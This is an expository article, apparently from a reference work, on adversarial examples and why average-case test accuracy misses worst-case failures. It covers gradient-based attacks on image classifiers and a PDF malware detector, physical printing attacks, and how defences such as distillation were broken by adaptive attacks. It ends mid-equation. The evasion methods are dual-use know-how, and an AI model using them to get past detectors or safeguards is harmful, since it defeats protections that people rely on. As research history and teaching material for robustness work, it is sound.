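# Adversarial examples and the limits of average-case evidence in machine learning

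## What a high test score measures and what it leaves out

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, the inputs are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that programs which recognised objects very accurately would misname a picture after a change that people could hardly see. Researchers have been trying to remove such errors ever since. The finding also became a reference point in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. It suggests, by analogy, that a method for making an AI system behave well may work on typical inputs and still fail once something searches hard for inputs on which the system goes wrong. Judging that argument depends on knowing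 what a test score measures, and what a search can find that the score does not measure.

### Classifiers, training and the 2012 ImageNet result

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. The input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour channel at each pixel, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers. A classifier for ten kinds of object computes ten scores from this list and returns the label with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores through many layers of simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them.

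Training sets the network's parameters. Engineers collect pictures with correct labels and choose a loss function, which is close to zero when the network scores the correct label highly and large when it scores another label higher. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. A procedure called gradient descent computes the gradient on a batch of pictures, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

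A network with millions of parameters can nearly memorise its training pictures, so a good result on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some labelled pictures from the same source out of training, as a held-out test set, and report the share that the trained network gets right.

The test score gained its authority from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which began in 2010. Its organisers describe the set-up in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). They gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, had people label each with one of 1,000 categories, and released the test pictures without their labels. Entrants sent their predictions to a server, which scored them. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label was not among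 the program's five best guesses.

The winning entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet, and reached 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used more conventional methods and had 26.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point, and in 2013 the vast majority of entries used networks of the same general kind. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) cites a remark by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of the approach, that the mainstream of the field had "largely forsaken" these networks until that contest. The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task. A trained person has an error of about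 5% on it, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Scores on a held-out test set had settled a long disagreement about methods, and researchers understandably came to treat a high score as the sign of success.

### Average-case error

What the number estimates has an exact definition. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the parameters of the network and $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss on that input. The average-case error is

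$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of labelled inputs, which specifies how often each one occurs. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over infinitely many draws from $D$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $R(\theta)$ is the error rate and $1 - R(\theta)$ is the average-case accuracy.

Researchers cannot draw endlessly from $D$, so they average the loss over the test set instead. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many test sets, and it quickly becomes more precise as the test set grows. With 100,000 independent test pictures and a true error rate of 16.4%, the typical sampling error is about 0.12 percentage points, so chance in the selection of test pictures cannot explain a lead of almost ten points.

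The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from $D$. It also concerns only average performance, so it does not establish how badly the network performs on its worst inputs or how easily someone could find them.

### One error in a million

Suppose a classifier is wrong on one input in a million. The chance that $n$ independent random draws include at least one error is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{n}.$$

If a model errs on one input in a million, a test of 1,000 independently drawn inputs has about a 0.001 chance of including an error, so about 999 of every 1,000 testers would report a perfect score. A perfect score on 1,000 inputs does show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below roughly 0.3%, but that bound is 3,000 times the true rate. Someone who checked the model's answers on ten million independent draws would have about a 0.99995 chance of finding at least one error.

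A classifier may be wrong on only one in a million randomly drawn inputs. But if a searcher draws ten million inputs and keeps only the one with the highest loss, the same classifier will almost always be wrong on that input. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects inputs or actions for a high score, rather than drawing them at random. Its simplest form is keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ draws, where a larger $n$ means more pressure.

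Average-case accuracy is the right measure for many purposes, such as sorting holiday photographs, where one mistake in a million is tolerable. It is the wrong measure when a single failure would do great harm, when the system is used an enormous number of times, or when something is selecting the inputs.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that random testing needs at least $1/\epsilon$ trials to show that a failure rate is below some small $\epsilon$. If one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, a car company has to drive at least 100 million miles before it can be reasonably confident in its car. The paper reports experiments on programs trained in simulators, one to drive a car and one to keep a humanoid body standing. The typical humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would have needed over 300,000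 random episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

One study replaced random testing with a directed search. Pass-or-fail results alone could not guide the search because almost every trial passed, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, using records of earlier, clumsier versions of the same program. The search drew many starting conditions at random and ran only the one with the highest predicted probability. It typically found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. These results depend on the finished program failing in ways related to its earlier versions, and on a simulator that can easily determine with certainty whether the body fell. Every starting condition came from the ordinary training distribution,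 so the average already covered these failures, but random testing would still have missed them.

Volume alone can do the work of a searcher. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so each query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of drawing out a given bad behaviour, and the chance that at least one of $n$ queries does so is

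$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. Most of the risk often sits in the few queries with the largest $p_i$, and the largest value in a sample grows as the sample does.

Jones and colleagues also show that a random sample can carry information about failures it does not contain. Because $p_i$ is continuous, one can measure it on queries that have not yet produced a failure, see how the largest values grow with the number of queries, and extrapolate. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An adversary who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption, and the simulated misusers in these experiments did not adapt.

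### Worst-case error within a budget

The adversary in the image case begins with a real picture and changes it a little, which calls for a measure of "a little". Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, one entry $\delta_i$ for each number in the picture. Two measures dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity size of a change to an input is the largest change to any single number. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one. If an attacker raises one number by 3 steps, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the L-infinity size is 4 and the L2 size is 5.

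A perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the size of the largest change an attacker may make to an input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, sets the budgets that much of the field uses. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, they are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. The two kinds of budget allow different changes. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change of L2 size 1.74, far over the L2 limit. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on a single number can move it by half the brightness range, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

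Researchers choose these limits on the size of a change so that no change within them should alter the correct label. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A slight rotation or colour shift can exceed the limits and still leave the object recognisable.

With $S$ for the set of changes the budget allows, the worst-case error is

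$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it standard to measure worst-case loss, $\rho$, by finding the highest loss that any allowed change to each picture can cause, then averaging over pictures. Leaving a picture unchanged is always allowed, so $\rho$ can never be smaller than $R$, the average loss on unchanged pictures, but it can be far larger. If a classifier gets 95 out of 100 pictures right, and some allowed change flips its answer on 60 of those 95, its accuracy is 95% on average and 35% in the worst case. More random testing on unchanged pictures would not reveal the second figure.

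Adversarial risk is not quite a worst-case measure, because it still averages over pictures. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from the loss on the single worst input that $D$ could ever produce. That global quantity is the natural concern where one failure would be a catastrophe, but searching the whole input space would take far too much computation, and the searcher would need to know the correct label at every point. Staying close to a labelled picture avoids the labelling problem, because the changed picture keeps the old label.

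The gradient also makes the search for adversarial examples efficient. Training uses the gradient to change the network's parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker who has a copy of the network can instead hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient to change the picture so that the loss rises. One such computation gives a useful direction for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture at once, whereas a random guess gives only a single loss value. The method Mądry and colleagues used, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the allowed limit on changes to the picture. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the result back within the limit when necessary. On CIFAR-10 and on a set of handwritten digits, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. For several pictures they restarted the search from 100,000 random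 points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that attacks of this type were finding close to the highest loss they could on those networks, although Mądry and colleagues allow that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

### Searching for failures and proving there are none

In the theory of algorithms, worst-case analysis means proving a theorem about the hardest possible input, for instance that a sorting method never needs more than a certain number of steps on any list of a given length. In the study of adversarial examples, it usually means using optimization to search for failures and reporting the results. This is weaker because, although any failure found is conclusive, finding none may mean either that the network is sound or that the search was poor.

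A held-out test average is as likely to be too high as too low. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that a worst-case error measured with a particular attack can be too low but not too high, because the attack may have missed the most damaging change. Computing the exact value is impractical for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that for these budgets the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the network grows. Researchers instead report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget, and, for some networks, a proven lower bound. A reported robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that the true figure on those pictures is at most 60%, and a better attack could lower the reported figure even if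 the network is unchanged.

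## Tiny image changes that defeat accurate classifiers, 2013 to 2016

### Evading spam and malware filters

People who build spam filters have never been able to assume that their inputs will keep coming from the same source, because spammers rewrite blocked messages, disguising suspicious words or adding words typical of honest mail. In a talk on adversarial examples, Goodfellow (2017), who contributed to most of the early image results, began his timeline in 2004 with *Adversarial Classification*, in which Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues fooled a spam filter. Such work dealt with simple classifiers, mostly linear ones, which multiply each input number by a fixed weight and add up the results.

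*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) extended such attacks to any classifier whose score has a gradient. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2013 and was posted online in 2017.) Its main test was the detection of malicious PDF files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure, and used the counts to compute a score that was high for malicious files. The attacker wanted to lower a malicious file's score without corrupting the file. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it, but anyone can append material, so the attacker could only raise the counts, and Biggio and colleagues capped the number of keywords added. They lowered the score by projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues later used on images.

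The researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, then missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added five to ten keywords. An attacker without a copy of the detector did nearly as well by having it classify 100 files, training a substitute on the results and attacking the substitute. According to the 2018 survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, these results were the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors could fail under such attacks, contrary to earlier claims.

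Neural networks looked much safer at first. Their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the objective, which made the file resemble known harmless files, and the search resumed. The networks had looked safe partly because the search had stalled. Designers of image defences would later make the same mistake on a larger scale, treating a stalled search as evidence of safety.

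None of this surprised people in computer security, who expect an opponent. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that most other researchers took little notice because, until about 2013, machine learning programs usually failed even on ordinary test inputs, so making one fail on purpose was of little interest.

### A by-product of studying what networks represent

The image result came from a group that, as Drago Anguelov recalls in a Weights & Biases interview, was a team of four he led at Google, working on recognising objects in pictures. Half the team used older methods, and the other half, Christian Szegedy and Dumitru Erhan, experimented with deep learning.

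Szegedy said in Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy* that he found the examples in 2011 and set them aside for more than a year. He and his manager had meant to write a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but never did, which he blames on his own laziness. Then Wojciech Zaremba suggested combining the finding with other people's observations about neural networks. Several contributors dropped out, so the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples, though its title was broader. The 2011 date relies on Szegedy's memory, and the earliest written record Goodfellow has is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, considers the discovery concurrent with Biggio's, which was published first.

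The fullest account of what Szegedy was looking for is second-hand, from notes on a Stanford lecture, *What are adversarial examples?*. According to the notes, he wanted to understand how an image network worked. He took a picture of one object and used the gradient to change it, step by step, until the network classified it as another. The picture hardly changed, though one would expect it to take on features of the new object. The published paper is consistent with this account. Researchers had been interpreting the units in a network's late layers one at a time, as if each stood for some feature of the picture, and the paper's other main finding was that random combinations of units could be interpreted just as readily. Neither source suggests that the team was looking for a security flaw.

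### The smallest change that alters the answer

The experiment started from a picture $x$, with each of its $n$ numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and from a wrong label $t$ chosen in advance. The task was to find the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The condition $f(x+\delta)=t$ is all-or-nothing, so it gives a search no hint about which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the label $t$, which falls gradually as the network comes closer to answering $t$:

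$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2+L(\theta,x+\delta,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the sum penalises changes to the picture. For a given $c$ they minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the gradient and an estimate of how the gradient is changing. They checked whether the network now answered $t$, and repeated the procedure with other values of $c$ to find a small change that worked. If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the procedure would find the smallest change exactly. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the changes they found may not be the smallest that work.

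"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported tiny changes that made networks misclassify every picture tested. The networks included several for handwritten digits and AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, which labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after they were altered. Over 64 pictures, the root mean square change in pixel values averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and people could not see the difference.

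To test whether any disturbance of this size would have upset the networks, the researchers added random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of pictures with 784 pixels each. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes computed to cause errors, with an average size of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. Such small changes cause errors only in certain directions, which random sampling almost never finds, so testing with random noise does not reveal the problem.

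The researchers also tested whether the errors were specific to one network. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves with no picture in common and trained a network on each. Changes crafted against the first network, at the smallest size that fooled it, made the second err on only 5.9% of the digits, compared with 2.4% for noise of the same size. When they enlarged the crafted changes to an average size of 0.1, the second network erred on 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The abstract's claim that the same change can fool a network trained on different data is true, but transfer was weak at the smallest sizes and increased when the changes were enlarged. Transfer matters in practice because it lets an attacker work without a copy of the target, much as Biggio's attacker did by using a substitute.

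Szegedy and colleagues did not know the cause. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a random draw almost never produces one, yet present near every point.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected that picture. They proposed that the cause is simple, and that an attack can be correspondingly cheap. The fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every number by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

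$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This requires one gradient computation, where Szegedy's method needed a whole optimization for each picture.

The best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled it a panda with 60% confidence, meaning the probability the network assigned to its answer. After each number representing the image was changed by 0.007, the network labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was applied to the high-precision numbers inside the computer. It was too small to alter the image file used for publication, so the two printed pandas are identical.

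The larger tests used bigger changes on smaller pictures, and gave these results:

| Classifier | Pictures | Change per number | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on its errors |

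A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. The changes in these rows are visible. A shift of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, although MNIST digits are almost pure black and white and people read the altered ones easily. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.1 applies to rescaled images, so it is not directly comparable with the later standard budget of 8/255.

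The high confidence troubled the researchers as much as the errors did. A system that has low confidence when it is wrong can refer the case to a person. The maxout network had high confidence in its errors, and of the four classifiers only the RBF network had low confidence. Its units respond only near particular points, so its confidence is low everywhere else, but for the same reason it generalises poorly to new pictures.

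### Many small changes that add up

The explanation starts with a linear classifier, whose score is the sum of each input number times its weight, $w^\top x=\sum_i w_i x_i$. A change $\delta$ shifts the score by $w^\top\delta$. If no number may move by more than $\epsilon$, the largest shift comes from raising every number with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every number with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. If the weights have average size $m$, the shift is

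$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n.$$

It grows with the number of inputs, while the size of the change to any one number stays at $\epsilon$.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $n=150{,}528$ numbers. Let every weight have size 0.01 and let each number move by 0.004, about one brightness step out of 255. The crafted change shifts the score by

$$0.004\times0.01\times150{,}528\approx6.0.$$

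If a two-class model's score is the logarithm of the odds, shifting the score by 6.0 is enough to lower the probability of the right answer from 95% to 5%.

Now give each number the same change of 0.004 but choose its sign by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size is

$$\epsilon\,m\sqrt{n}=0.004\times0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.016.$$

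The crafted change is therefore stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, here about 388. To match its effect, a random change would typically have to move each number by 1.55, more than the whole brightness range.

The same calculation roughly explains Szegedy's noise control. For MNIST digits $\sqrt{n}$ is 28, so noise would need to be about 28 times the crafted change of 0.06, or 1.7, to have the same typical effect on a linear score. In the experiment, noise of size 1 caused errors on about half of the digits. A linear calculation cannot give the exact figure for a classifier with ten classes, but it gives the right scale. The same arithmetic applies to Biggio's linear detector, with a different limit on the change. When the limit applies to the total change, the best attack puts all of it into the input with the largest weight. In the PDF experiments, the attack did raise the count of one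 keyword to its maximum before moving on to the next.

The evidence that this explanation extends from linear classifiers to deep networks is empirical. Designers choose nearly linear units because they make gradient descent work well, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the resulting networks are too linear to resist a linear attack. Their one-step attack would not work so often if the loss curved sharply near the picture. When they varied $\epsilon$, the size of the change, for a single digit, the scores for the ten classes followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. Adversarial examples therefore filled broad regions, and an attacker needed only roughly the right direction. This counts against the guess that they are scattered finely among ordinary inputs, like the rational numbers among the reals.

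Adversarial examples would naturally transfer between separately trained networks if those networks ended up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by showing a linear classifier adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When both got a picture wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. The researchers conclude that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all of them. They also averaged the answers of twelve networks to see whether their individual errors would cancel out, but the group still got 91.1% of the adversarial digits wrong.

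The argument assumes that the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. If their size were proportional to $1/n$, the shift $\epsilon mn$ would not grow with $n$, and larger pictures would not make the classifier more vulnerable. The derivation does not show which case holds for trained networks, so the argument depends on experiments. The experiments established that near-linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but left open whether it is the main reason accurate networks have them. Researchers proposed other explanations from 2018 onwards.

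### Printing the pictures and photographing them

All these attacks changed the classifier's numerical input directly. An attacker of a robot or a surveillance camera cannot do that, and changes of one or two brightness steps might well disappear when a picture is printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether such changes survive, using Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They printed unaltered and altered pictures side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light. Software then cropped out each picture and passed it to the classifier. They used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each combination of attack and budget, and did nothing to help the changes survive.

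With the one-step method and a budget of 16 brightness steps out of 255, the classifier's first guess was right on 79.8% of the photographed clean pictures and 36.4% of the photographed altered ones. It had been right on 36.3% of the altered pictures before printing, so printing and photographing them barely changed the attack's average effect. With a budget of 4 steps, the classifier was right on 72.5% of the photographed clean pictures and 52.9% of the altered ones.

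An attack that takes many small steps towards the label the network considers least likely gave the opposite result. At 16 steps it cut the classifier's accuracy on the digital files to 1.0%, far lower than under the one-step method. After the same altered pictures were printed and photographed, accuracy rose to 60.0%, against 71.1% for clean ones. At 8 steps it rose from zero to 69.6%, against 76.5%. Finer adjustments to the pixel values survived printing and photographing less well. In separate trials, blur, added noise and ordinary image compression had a similar effect, undoing up to 80 or 90% of the errors caused by the many-step attacks.

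These numbers are rough. With 102 pictures, the sampling error is four or five percentage points, and the same classifier's accuracy on clean digital pictures ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across the twelve sets. The gap of more than forty points at the largest budget is much larger than this variation. Kurakin and colleagues held the camera roughly straight in front of the page and had full access to the classifier. To show that full access was not essential, they held some of the printouts up to a phone app running a different model. The app also misclassified them, but they tested only a few pictures and reported no error rate.

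### The Potemkin village

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the findings of 2013 and 2014 that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label. They compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a sham settlement built to impress visitors, because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs that rarely occur in such data.

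"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gave two kinds of evidence that accurate classifiers had not learned concepts such as digits in any sense a person would recognise. First, small crafted changes to ordinary pictures caused errors in nearly every classifier tested. Second, a maxout network mistook random noise for digits without any crafting. The test used 10,000 pictures of pure noise and counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above one half. The network made errors on 98.35% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors.

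The inference about concepts goes further than the data, however. A reading group that discussed Szegedy's paper in November 2014 gave a deflationary view in its notes, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). A training set of ten million pictures is a set of isolated points, and training to do well on that distribution does not constrain what happens at small scales between them. On this view the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". Goodfellow and colleagues come close to agreeing when they observe that standard training does not specify that the resulting function should resist adversarial examples. The two sides accept the same facts but differ on whether to blame the network for failing to understand digits or the people who trained it for asking only for a good average. No experiment of the period could decide between them.

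The test scores remained valid because adversarial examples, as Goodfellow says, are very unlikely to occur naturally. The findings did refute the assumption that a classifier that labels a test picture correctly will also correctly label pictures that look identical to it. They gave much less reason for alarm about attacks on working systems. Goodfellow later called the study of small changes a toy problem for basic research and said it was not a current, applied security problem.

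No one yet knew how hard the errors would be to remove. Goodfellow and colleagues were hopeful because a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that resists such changes. Training on examples from their own one-step attack also cut a maxout network's error on that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they noted that no model had yet resisted adversarial changes while keeping the best accuracy on unaltered pictures.

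## Defences that passed their own tests and then failed, 2016 to 2020

Researchers soon proposed ways to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. The natural test of such a defence is to run the published attacks on the protected network and count how many still succeed. For several years this test gave encouraging results, but most of the defences later failed.

### Defensive distillation

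Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the most promising early defences. It concerns the last stage of a classifier, where a function called the softmax turns the score $z_i$ for each class into a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. The designers train a first network at a high temperature and record the probabilities it gives for every training picture. For a handwritten 7, the record might be 80% "seven" and 20% "one". They then train a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. When the second network classifies new pictures, they set $T$ back to 1.

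Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attacks depend on large gradients, because a large gradient lets a small change to the picture move the output a long way. Distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. They tested the protected networks with an attack that alters as few pixels as possible. Its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

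In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified a standard attack and made distilled networks give a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of MNIST pictures. The attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 of the 784. Their main change to the attack was to scale down the network's scores before they entered the softmax.

Defensive distillation trains a network at a softmax temperature of $T=100$, then sets $T$ back to 1 for use. Training at $T=100$ divides every score by 100 inside the softmax, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Suppose an ordinary network has two classes and their scores differ by 5. At $T=1$ the losing class gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{5})$, about 0.7%. After distillation the scores differ by about 500, and the losing class gets a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which rounds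 to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The rate at which a probability $p$ changes with the score difference is $p(1-p)$, so that rounds to zero too, and the attack has no direction to follow. Yet multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which one is highest, so every picture keeps its label.

The measurements are consistent with this account. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Papernot and colleagues had found that raising the temperature steadily lowered the success of their attack on MNIST, from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$. Carlini and Wagner reproduced that pattern with the same attack, but with their own L2 attack, the average change needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with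 the temperature (−0.05).

Their new attacks avoided the softmax and worked on the scores themselves. To make the network answer $t$, the L2 attack minimises the size of the change plus a multiple of

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

This term falls as the score for $t$ rises relative to the highest other score, and it stops falling once $t$ leads by the margin $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0$ the image only just crosses the decision boundary. With a larger $\kappa$ the network misclassifies the image with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner found that such images, made on an ordinary network, also fooled a distilled one, so they could get past the defence without using its gradients.

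Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every picture, with or without distillation, but they counted a success however large the change was, so the sizes of the changes are more informative. With a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, distillation raised the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value, which is a little harsh given the CIFAR-10 result. Still, the average L-infinity change on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.013 to 0.023, which is within the later standard budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The designers had claimed that their defence stopped about 19 attacks in 20. The fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the scores, and this remained unexplained.

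### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Researchers call this side effect gradient masking. The network still makes errors on pictures close to the originals, but its gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Biggio's team had seen the same effect in malware detectors.

The remedy is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and respecting only the stated limits on the attacker, such as the perturbation budget. An unmodified published attack does not qualify, however strong it was against earlier networks. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

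Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is masking its gradients. A single-step attack may do better than one that takes many steps, or an attacker without a copy of the network may do better than one who has it. Random guessing may find errors that a gradient-based attack misses, and allowing larger changes to the picture may not give the attacker more successes. Attacks may also fail with no limit on the change, even though the attacker could then replace the picture altogether.

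The last check applies to any classifier, defended or not. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports tests on networks that read marks on voting papers. On one of them, ResNet-20, gradient masking affected every many-step attack that used the standard loss. On one data set, that network still had 16% accuracy against an attack that could change every pixel by the entire brightness range, when its accuracy should have been zero. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that masking can be strong even in networks built only from smooth operations. A designer can therefore mask gradients by accident, even when nothing in the design obviously blocks them.

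### Nine defences from one conference

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Leaving out two papers with mathematical proofs, they found nine that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

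Some of the defences produced masking by design, through a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of yes-or-no digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually alters none of the digits, and the gradient through this step is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards to get its answer. When they computed the gradient, which means working backwards through the layers, they substituted a smooth ramp for the staircase. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In its simplest form the defence is a cleaning step $g$ that hardly changes the picture, so $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker treats $g$ as if it did nothing:

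$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is good enough.

Other designers added randomness. One defence resized each ImageNet picture at random, to between 299 and 330 pixels across, and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame. An attack computed for one size and position often failed for the next. There are 12,528 combinations, and the designers dismissed an attack on a much larger share of them as "computationally impossible". An attacker does not have to try them all, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Writing $t$ for a random transformation,

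$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

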